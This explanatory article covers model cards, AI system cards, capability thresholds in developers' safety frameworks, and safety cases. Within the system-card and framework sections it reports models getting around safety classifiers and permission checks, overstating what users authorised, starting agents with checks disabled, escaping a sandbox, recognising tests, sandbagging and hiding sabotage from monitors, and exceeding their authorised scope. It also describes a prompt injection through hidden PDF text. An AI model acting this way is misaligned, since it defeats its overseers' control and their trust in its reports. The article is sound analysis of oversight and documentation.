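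Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. They suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it can't easily explain why downloads rose clearly in only one batch. It is still unclear whether adding cards increases downloads, because the two batches gave different results and included few models.

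Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, looked for the same link in a much larger sample but without an experiment. They compared the top 10% of 66,909 Hugging Face models by downloads with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. The groups overlap a good deal, and the size of the difference implies that a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen model from the other group about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues make no causal claim. A well-known company may write longer cards and also attract more downloads because of its name, and the study could not fully separate the effect of the name from that of the card.

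Among the 500 most downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relation between downloads and the number of governance-related terms in the documentation. The number of terms depended more on the developer. Documentation for Meta's and Google's models had many, while documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models had few, although Qwen made up almost a fifth of the sample. Users may favour a card with working code examples and links to a paper without caring about its section on risks. If so, market demand will lead developers to improve the usage instructions but not the limitations section.

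### Intended use in general-purpose models

The Intended Use section works well for a model that does one thing. The smile detector's card rules out emotion detection, which a buyer might mistakenly use it for. Mitchell and colleagues give another example of a clear limit, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". They let developers define the intended use as broadly or narrowly as they like, which causes little trouble when the choice is between recognising plants worldwide and only in the Pacific Northwest.

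A general-purpose language model has no such natural boundary. The model in the invoice agent also writes poems and code for other customers. A card that gives its intended use as "business and research tasks" covers paying invoices but doesn't help the company decide whether to let the model pay them. A card that named only the tasks the developer had tested would exclude most of what customers do with the model. The Factors section has a similar difficulty. The developer of a smile detector can guess that lighting matters, but the developer of a language model has no particular reason to test it on handwritten invoices from suppliers in Portugal.

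Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models on open platforms. Earlier studies of narrower models had found that developers generally knew what to document but lacked time or support. The developers in this study were often unsure what they could measure at all. One tested his image-and-text model for bias with an established benchmark because it was easy to run and others had used it. He reported nothing about hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) because he rarely saw companies use benchmarks for them. Another considered toxicity and bias too hard to document because they vary between cultures. Tang and colleagues object that methods exist for measuring both across cultures, so what went into the cards depended on how hard developers thought it was to document.

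The developers also disagreed about who should document a model's risks and intended uses. One company may train a model, a second may fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower purpose), and a third may build a product on it. Each has some reason to leave the documentation to another, since the first doesn't know the final use and the third doesn't know the training data. Fine-tuning can also make the original model card wrong. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned versions were 21 times more likely than the original model to produce toxic text.

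Instead of listing every legitimate purpose, some developers publish an acceptable use policy that lists what users may not do. It might forbid help with weapons or fraud, for example. Of Chae and colleagues' 500 models, 106 had such a policy. However, 61% of the models came with permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights to use, change and pass on the work. A policy published beside such a licence may not bind anyone, because the licence has already given permission. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licence terms mention it. Paying invoices is a lawful use, so even an enforceable policy would not show the company with the invoice agent whether the model does it well.

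The company knows its own use, so it can write the part that the developer cannot. At 98% reliability, the agent would mishandle about 8 of the company's 400 monthly invoices. Suppose 4 of those errors are among 380 typed invoices, a rate of about 1%, and the other 4 are among 20 handwritten ones, a rate of 20%. The 20% rate is uncertain because there are so few handwritten invoices, but it gives the company reason to send those invoices to a person while it tests more. The smile detector's analysis made the same kind of comparison between groups of people. System cards cover the filters, tools and payment rules around the model, which also affect the result.

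### Reliance on the writer's integrity

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its writer's honesty. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to stop writers from misleading readers, intentionally or not. In interviews by Tang and colleagues, one developer asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses when they could praise the model's potential. Others withheld details of their training data because some of it was under copyright or because a competitor could use it. Developers who did write about ethics saw little benefit. One had documented bias and limitations at length and never received a comment on that section.

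A common template makes omissions easier to see. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had a language model rearrange 48 existing cards under the original headings plus two new ones, on how to use the model and what hardware it needs. For the median card, 4.5% of the individual facts went missing, and 1.9% of the sections contained misplaced material. Where the original card had no information for a heading, the program wrote "Not available," so readers can see what is missing, though someone still has to supply it.

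Toma and colleagues also built a program that writes a card from scratch, using the model's files and any research paper about it. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) describes an earlier attempt, in which the language models of the time were bad at answering twenty standard questions about a model from its paper. The newer program produced entirely correct cards for 26 of the 48 models, and most of the others had only minor errors, typically in one section. It was weakest on Caveats and Recommendations, which call for judgement, and it depended heavily on the research paper. These results probably overstate how well the program would do on the models most in need of a card. Toma and colleagues chose popular models that already had long cards, while the models that most need one often have no paper.

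Generating a model card automatically from a paper saves effort, but the card can't include weaknesses that the developer never tested for or chose to leave out of the paper. Automation helps more when software records facts directly. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 came from tools that train a model and write part of its card at the same time, so the developer did not have to remember to report the emissions or decide whether to disclose them.

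Mitchell and colleagues proposed combining cards with audits by outsiders, deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and better channels for users' complaints. Auditors need access to the model and to suitable test data, so Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to evaluate on public datasets. Anyone with the smile detector and CelebA could recalculate the false discovery rate for older men. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes such a check on 500 models, comparing the scores on their cards with scores from new tests. Models with more thorough cards performed only slightly better, and the study concluded that documentation alone is not a reliable guide to performance.

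An auditor who reruns the tests published in a model card will catch false results but won't notice results that were left out. Users found the fault in the first toxicity classifier only by trying the word "gay", before any model card existed. Hugging Face cards don't go through anything like scientific peer review, as Liang and colleagues point out, so outsiders check them only when they choose to or, for the largest models, where a law requires it.

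## System cards

A *system card* is a document that reports the risks, tests and safeguards of a system as released. Several leading developers publish one with each major release, and some run to more than 200 pages. Unlike a model card, a system card should cover what the developer adds to the trained network, such as filters, instructions and limits on who may use it, because these affect how much harm the network can do.

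### History of the term

Meta published a system card in 2022 to explain how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. Several models and rules together produce the ranking, so a card for any one model could not explain why a post appears at the top. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea that risk arises where data, model and product meet. Meta went on to publish 22 cards, mostly about ranking and search on Facebook and Instagram, in language meant for ordinary users.

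Also in 2022, Furkan Gursoy and Ioannis Kakadiaris proposed system cards for algorithms that help public bodies make decisions about people, for example by predicting who will reoffend. Their card is a scorecard that presents the results of an audit against 56 criteria, which cover the data, the model, the code and the system as a whole.

OpenAI gave the term its present meaning with its card for GPT-4 in March 2023. The card described the dangers testers had found in the model and what OpenAI had done about them, and compared an early version of the model with the launch version. OpenAI was writing about its own product, whereas Gursoy and Kakadiaris had wanted a card to present the findings of an audit.

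Developers still use the names loosely. Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" in one place in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Four days later, it made another correction that called the equivalent document for Opus 4.5 a "model card". Google publishes model cards for Gemini, and Microsoft calls its documents for Copilot "Transparency Notes", although Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider them equivalent to system cards. A document's title therefore doesn't reliably show whether it covers the safeguards.

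### What the system adds to the model

Filters are the most visible addition. Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model for general use, comes with classifiers, programs that detect and block forbidden requests, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw. A system card should report how often people get past the filters and how often the filters block harmless work.

The developer's instructions to the model also change the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of the model inside claude.ai, the company's chat website. The safety instructions there improved its handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. A business that runs the model in its own software with its own instructions may not get that improvement.

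Monitoring can find behaviour that is too rare for tests to catch. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and saw the model work around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes overstate what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At that rate, a test of 2,000 outputs would most likely contain no such case, but 10 million outputs could contain up to 1,000.

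Developers also have to choose whether to test with the safeguards on or off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the finished product's extra safeguards. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work and refused malicious requests least often. These results show how much the product depends on its outer safeguards, but not how often the product itself fails. For example, if a model refuses 80% of malicious requests and a filter stops three quarters of the rest, 5% get through, which can't be calculated from the model's refusal rate alone.

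After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that retrospective testing suggests its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This is a claim about a whole system. Even if it is right, the safeguards protect nobody when the developer runs the model without them.

### Anatomy of a 2026 card

Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The table lists the card's main sections and gives one or two findings from each.

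| Section | Pages | What it covers | Selected findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, usage policy, how Anthropic tested | Anthropic ran most of the tests itself |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons; automation of AI research; risk from a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's | Could help someone with basic training make a known weapon; misalignment risk now "low", previously "very low" |
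| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; strength of the filters | Strongest overall cyber capabilities of any Anthropic model so far; no critical way around Fable's filters found |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias, elections | Worse than recent models on single harmful requests |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Criminal use of agents, influence campaigns, prompt injection | Anthropic's best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark |
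| Alignment assessment | 49 | Conduct, honesty, ability to evade oversight | Slightly worse than Opus 5 overall, better than Mythos 5 |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress | Broadly similar to earlier models |
| Capabilities | 40 | Benchmarks of coding, mathematics, office work and science | Better than Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most |

The first long section is named after Anthropic's safety framework. Benchmark scores, which dominate news coverage of a release, take up about a fifth of the document. The alignment assessment is longer and combines very different kinds of evidence: automated audits in simulated situations, logs of internal use, a review of the training data, analyses of the network's inner workings, and Claude's own review of the assessment.

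Outsiders contributed to several sections. METR tested the model's ability to do AI research, and its results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model remains well below the company's human researchers. Outside testers also attacked the cyber filters and tried prompt injections. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 read files elsewhere by exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated this low severity but still reported it, so readers can disagree with the rating.

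Readers must take much of the rest on Anthropic's word. Nobody outside the company can recalculate the 0.01% figure without its internal logs, or confirm that Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch without knowing which requests were blocked. Benchmarks with public tasks are easier to repeat, but restrictions on access limit this for tests of dangerous capabilities. A researcher who has access only to Fable cannot fully repeat the cyber tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos, because Fable's filters would block some of the work.

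Independent testers can also receive a different version of the model from the one released. For the next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had received an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the released one. METR judged that this version was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. METR's summary also included Anthropic's report that the model did better on research tasks than its predecessors, so even the section on outside testing contained company claims.

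### One model with two levels of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. One model card would therefore be enough for both, but a system card has to treat them separately because their safeguards differ.

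| | Model card for both | System card: Fable 5.1 | System card: Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data up to June 2026; produces text only | Same | Same |
| Dangerous abilities | Scores with filters off | Scores with filters on, and attempts to get past them | Scores with whichever filters remain |
| Access | Outside its scope | Anyone | Vetted people and organisations |
| Biology filters | Outside its scope | On | Relaxed for approved life scientists |
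| Cyber filters | Outside its scope | On, but the search for flaws in source code is allowed | To be relaxed for approved organisations "in the near future" |

A reader of the model card alone could learn that the network is good at exploiting software, but not whether the public can use it for that. Someone who read only about Fable's filters might wrongly conclude that the network is weak. Anthropic covers both configurations in one document and marks which one it tested each time, but it describes Mythos 5.1 inconsistently, with "more permissive safeguards" in the summary and "no safeguards" in the methods section. The difference matters to a hospital or laboratory that applies for Mythos and needs to know which requests it will still refuse. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, so some results are for a version that no customer can use.

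Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on the same weights. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can buy it, including those without direct access to Mythos. It lets customers use Mythos's abilities, but only through a tool built for one purpose. Neither the Fable nor the Mythos column describes this product, so it needs its own description.

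Fable also contains more than one model. When its filters stop a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic named Opus 4.8 as the substitute in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and said the switch happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security reports that in Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A fallback model therefore handled some of Fable's tasks in the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam.

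The switch could affect the invoice agent too. Suppose the company uses Fable and receives a bill for "penetration testing", a legitimate service in which specialists attack a client's computers to find weaknesses. If the filter mistook the bill for a request for an attack, a model the company had never tested would read it. An average over all of Anthropic's users is a poor guide to how often this would happen to one company. The company could find out by including such bills in its own test set.

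Anthropic can change the safeguards without retraining the model. According to Help Net Security, the filters in Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than its predecessor's, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If these two categories account for all the blocks, roughly three quarters of the predecessor's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks alone cannot confirm this, because a filter can also block fewer requests by letting harmful ones through. After the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic (2026) had to edit the models' system card because some concerns in it applied to an earlier version of the safeguards, a change that a model card would not have needed.

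### OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published a short safety overview and a full system card for GPT-6 Astra. The *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) opens with a numbered list of the most important points. The first is that Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The full card, published as a web page (OpenAI, 2026), begins with the same overview.

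OpenAI extends this page as it releases more products. On 22 September it added an appendix on two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another on dots, agents that run continuously and use Astra. Anthropic instead wrote a separate card for Opus 5.5, three weeks after its card for Fable 5.1. A separate card is easier to cite and to compare with its predecessor. OpenAI's arrangement keeps related products together, but it puts dots, a new kind of system, in an appendix to Astra's card.

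A system card that changes after publication also needs dates. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. It also updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix, so the card now has two sets of results for those tests. Anyone who quotes them has to say which set they mean.

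Earlier OpenAI cards were much shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found the GPT-5.5 card sparse after reading Anthropic's. A buyer with an hour to read may still learn more from a numbered list than from 49 pages on alignment, but the details matter to a reader who wants to test a conclusion.

Both companies published results that reflect badly on their models. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is harder than GPT-5.6 to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Forkast reports that a monitor that sees only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. This weakens OpenAI's finding that Astra never went beyond its permitted target.

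### Red Hat's machine-readable cards

Long prose reports are hard to compare, and a person has to notice when they go out of date. In September 2025, Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat proposed the hazard-aware system card, a structured record that both people and software can read. It covers the system's purpose and limits, its models and data, its test results, its known weaknesses, and the safety problems that the developer has fixed. The card either includes the model card or links to it.

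The main new feature is an identifier for each safety hazard. Computer security already has such a scheme, CVE, which gives every publicly known software flaw a number so that a supplier, its customers and their scanning tools can use the same label for it. Red Hat's AI Safety Hazard (ASH) identifiers would do the same for safety problems, such as harmful output, that may not involve a security flaw.

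Red Hat expects tools to write and read these cards as part of the software pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases a program. For the invoice agent, the process might work like this:

1. A tester finds that hidden text in a PDF can change the account that receives a payment. The company records the hazard under an identifier.
2. An engineer restricts the payment tool to accounts in the supplier register. The record links the hazard to this fix, with the version and the date.
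3. Whenever the pipeline builds a new version of the agent, it writes the current model, tools, filters and test results into the card.
4. Before release, another program reads the card. It stops the release if the hazard has no fix, or if the model has changed since anyone last tested the fix.

A prose report cannot trigger the last step. The format would also suit facts that Anthropic's customers now have to look for in long documents or launch posts, such as which model answers when Fable's filters block a request. Frequent updates matter because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a change to the model or the software around it can make an accurate assessment misleading within days or weeks.

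However, structured fields are a poor place for an argument. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain, but a field with the value "low" would omit that reason. Hazard lists can also make a supplier that searches hard and publishes 40 hazards with their fixes look more dangerous than one that never searched and publishes none. Customers can't judge from the entry "fixed" how well a fix works unless the card links to a test they can run. Red Hat has published a card for Ask Red Hat, a chatbot for its subscribers, but still only envisions the tools that would generate and read cards automatically.

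### Can outsiders hold a developer to its claims?

The usual objection to system cards is that the developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what to publish. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies checking their own homework. They point out that public documents rarely give enough detail for readers to tell exactly how a test was run, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

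Even when Anthropic publishes a model's test results, it has considerable room in how it interprets them. On a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test no longer separated strong models from stronger ones and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sound, but Anthropic knew that the targets were simulated before it ran the test, so a reader may wonder which result would have counted. thezvi similarly complains that Anthropic did not specify what score on the biology and cyber tests for Mythos 5.2 would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic had also made one of its risk thresholds harder for a model to reach. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic described this change as a clarification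 in its card but as a revision in the policy itself.

Defenders of system cards can reply that a published claim is open to correction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic later admitted that it had also used the public test set, though not the semi-private set behind the published scores. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had misattributed a quotation to that model and needed corrections to the findings of an outside tester, Eleos AI Research. For 16 days, the summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave the misalignment risk as "low" instead of "very low". September's card also gave the risk as "low", so anyone comparing it with an uncorrected copy of the earlier card would have missed that Anthropic had become more worried.

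Because system cards are published, readers can also track a figure from one card to the next. Anthropic's framework places additional requirements on the company once AI use doubles the speed of its research progress. The table shows estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving than before.

| Date (2026) | Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| September | Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 times |
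| Before November | Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's review | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

The first figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the second from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

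In the November card, Anthropic said it believed that internal use of Mythos 5.2 had not doubled its progress. thezvi replied that nobody could be confident of this, since 32 of the 100 fits behind the 1.88 figure reached 2 or more. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's confidence but a weaker one of its conclusion. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. On one reading, this means AI use sped up progress by about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below the threshold of 2, though the top of METR's interval would put it above. According to thezvi, a day after the release Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Readers could compare the three statements only because Anthropic had published both a number and its belief in the card.

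Readers could not check the number itself. METR spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but argues that the details would have shown competitors how to speed up too. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, though this is still better than having only Anthropic's judgement.

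## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Under the central rules of a developer's safety framework, if a model reaches a specified capability, called the *capability threshold*, specified safeguards must be in place before the developer takes the next step. That step may be public release, use by the developer's own staff, or further training. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published a framework.

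A developer can satisfy a capability threshold rule by showing that the model has not reached the threshold or by putting the required safeguards in place. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough from the threshold, or to deploy one that had passed it once the next set of safeguards was ready. Tests often don't settle whether a model has reached the threshold, so the developer also needs a default for doubtful cases. Assuming that the model hasn't reached it rewards weak testing, but the opposite assumption can mean paying for safeguards the model doesn't need.

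The frameworks deal with extreme harms. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the invoice agent sent €20,000 to a fraudster, the loss would be far too small to be relevant to either company's thresholds. The thresholds affect the agent only through the safeguards on the model inside it.

### The rule in two frameworks

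OpenAI applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to its models in 2026. The framework was still "the foundation" of the company's approach when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to deal with new laws. The comparison here uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Part of the rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
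| Test | Capability evaluations and expert judgement | No tests fixed in advance; a Risk Report every three to six months brings the evidence together |
| Safeguard | At High, protections before release; at Critical, during development too | A plan for Anthropic itself, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and a separate oversight trust |
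| If the safeguard is missing | No release at High; a halt to development at Critical | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattack capabilities, so no level of them triggers a safeguard under the policy. Anthropic does test its models for these capabilities and filter them in its products.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but Anthropic's is much lower. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if the rate of progress doubles, or if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Doubling the rate fits two years of progress into one, so if the effective computing power behind a model normally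 grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9²).

Anthropic revised this definition in July. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old pace, then AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

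### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then unreleased. Partly because of this uncertainty, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor the model wherever it acted as an agent.

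At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had left that standard blank in April 2025, so it had to work out the requirements when it already had the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that meanwhile, after the Hugging Face incident and the early findings on Astra, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Some Astra training and testing continued in environments that already met the new requirements. This was only a partial pause, and the framework makes no exception for smaller runs, but OpenAI could reply that it had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

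By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold's definition. It reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in the training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This is better evidence than the benchmarks because Astra had to find the flaws itself. However, the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only two, so the conclusion also depends on OpenAI's judgement of evidence it did not publish.

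OpenAI required safeguards against misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get past its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and filters provided a further barrier. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

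OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but its announcement gave no standard for judging them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the 2025 version of the framework clearly better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, since the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

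The model's abilities can also weaken the safeguards that the rule requires. Monitoring is one of the protections for Astra, but when OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. A monitor that was good enough for one model may therefore not be good enough for the next, though these results don't show that Astra evades monitoring in ordinary use.

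According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions will block some legitimate work to fix security flaws. OpenAI also warned that its monitor may stop tasks that seem unrelated to security or that run for a long time. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the programming interface stops. If the invoice agent used Astra through that interface, it could stop after paying a supplier but before recording the payment. The company would have to check the bank account before restarting the task, or it might pay twice.

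A developer can release a specialised cyber model even after rating it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a small group of vetted customers. According to OpenAI, its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber to chosen customers provides much of the protection against misuse that refusals provide for Astra.

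### Claude Opus 5.5 between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and judged that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. These are levels of ability to help make chemical and biological weapons, and they correspond to the first two thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy:

- **CB-1:** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
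- **CB-2:** The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

"Otherwise" in the second definition means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI similarly measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed comparison stops the threshold from rising as people get used to better tools. Without one, each new model might add only a little to what its predecessor could do, and none would appear to cross the threshold.

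At CB-1, Anthropic maintains what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include filters on requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report ways around the filters, and security controls against theft of the model's weights. At CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, but does not promise to reach SL4 itself. If Opus 5.5 had been found to reach CB-2, Anthropic would therefore have widened its filters but would not have been obliged to meet that security standard.

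It is harder to show that a model has not reached a threshold than to show that it has. A few working attacks were enough to show that Astra could exploit unknown flaws, but no single failed task can show that Opus 5.5 is unable to replace a leading weapons specialist. Nobody can run the full test, because that would mean building the weapon. Anthropic had the same problem with research automation in February, when it wrote that the threshold it then used was becoming harder to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still concluded that the model was below the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage.

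### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a capability threshold

In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

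A capability threshold alone doesn't account for how often a model exceeds its permission. Two models could be equally good at breaking into computers, while one exceeds its permission once in a million tasks and the other once in a hundred. Both would reach the same threshold, but the second would be far more dangerous to release.

A model's conduct can still affect whether it meets the safeguard requirements. At the Critical cyber level, OpenAI requires a very high standard of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developer intends. If GPT-6.1 Astra is at the same level as its predecessor, its poor conduct means that it lacks a required safeguard, and the ordinary rule is enough to block its release.

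OpenAI's framework includes a category for models that tend to undermine their safeguards, for instance by deceiving people or colluding with the model that monitors them. But it requires safeguards to withstand this behavior only if the model has reached High or Critical capability in one of the three main areas. A weaker model that kept deleting invoices to finish its task faster would not trigger any requirements. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI takes more account of how a system is used, because it depends partly on how much people rely on the system and what it can access. The same model could cross the threshold at an AI company, where it helps to train its successors, but not in an accounts department.

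### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 to require safety cases, and by November it had introduced them. A model now also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

A safety case for a coding agent might start from the claim that the agent will not cause serious harm by exceeding its permissions. Three claims could support it: the model rarely tries to exceed them, the monitor catches most attempts, and the sandbox limits the damage from the rest. Each needs its own evidence, such as tests of the model's behavior, planted violations that the monitor must find, and attacks on the sandbox. Suppose the model exceeds its permissions in 1 of 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses a tenth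 of those cases. In 10 million tasks, 100 violations would get past the monitor. The developer then has to show that the sandbox can contain them or that the harm would be small.

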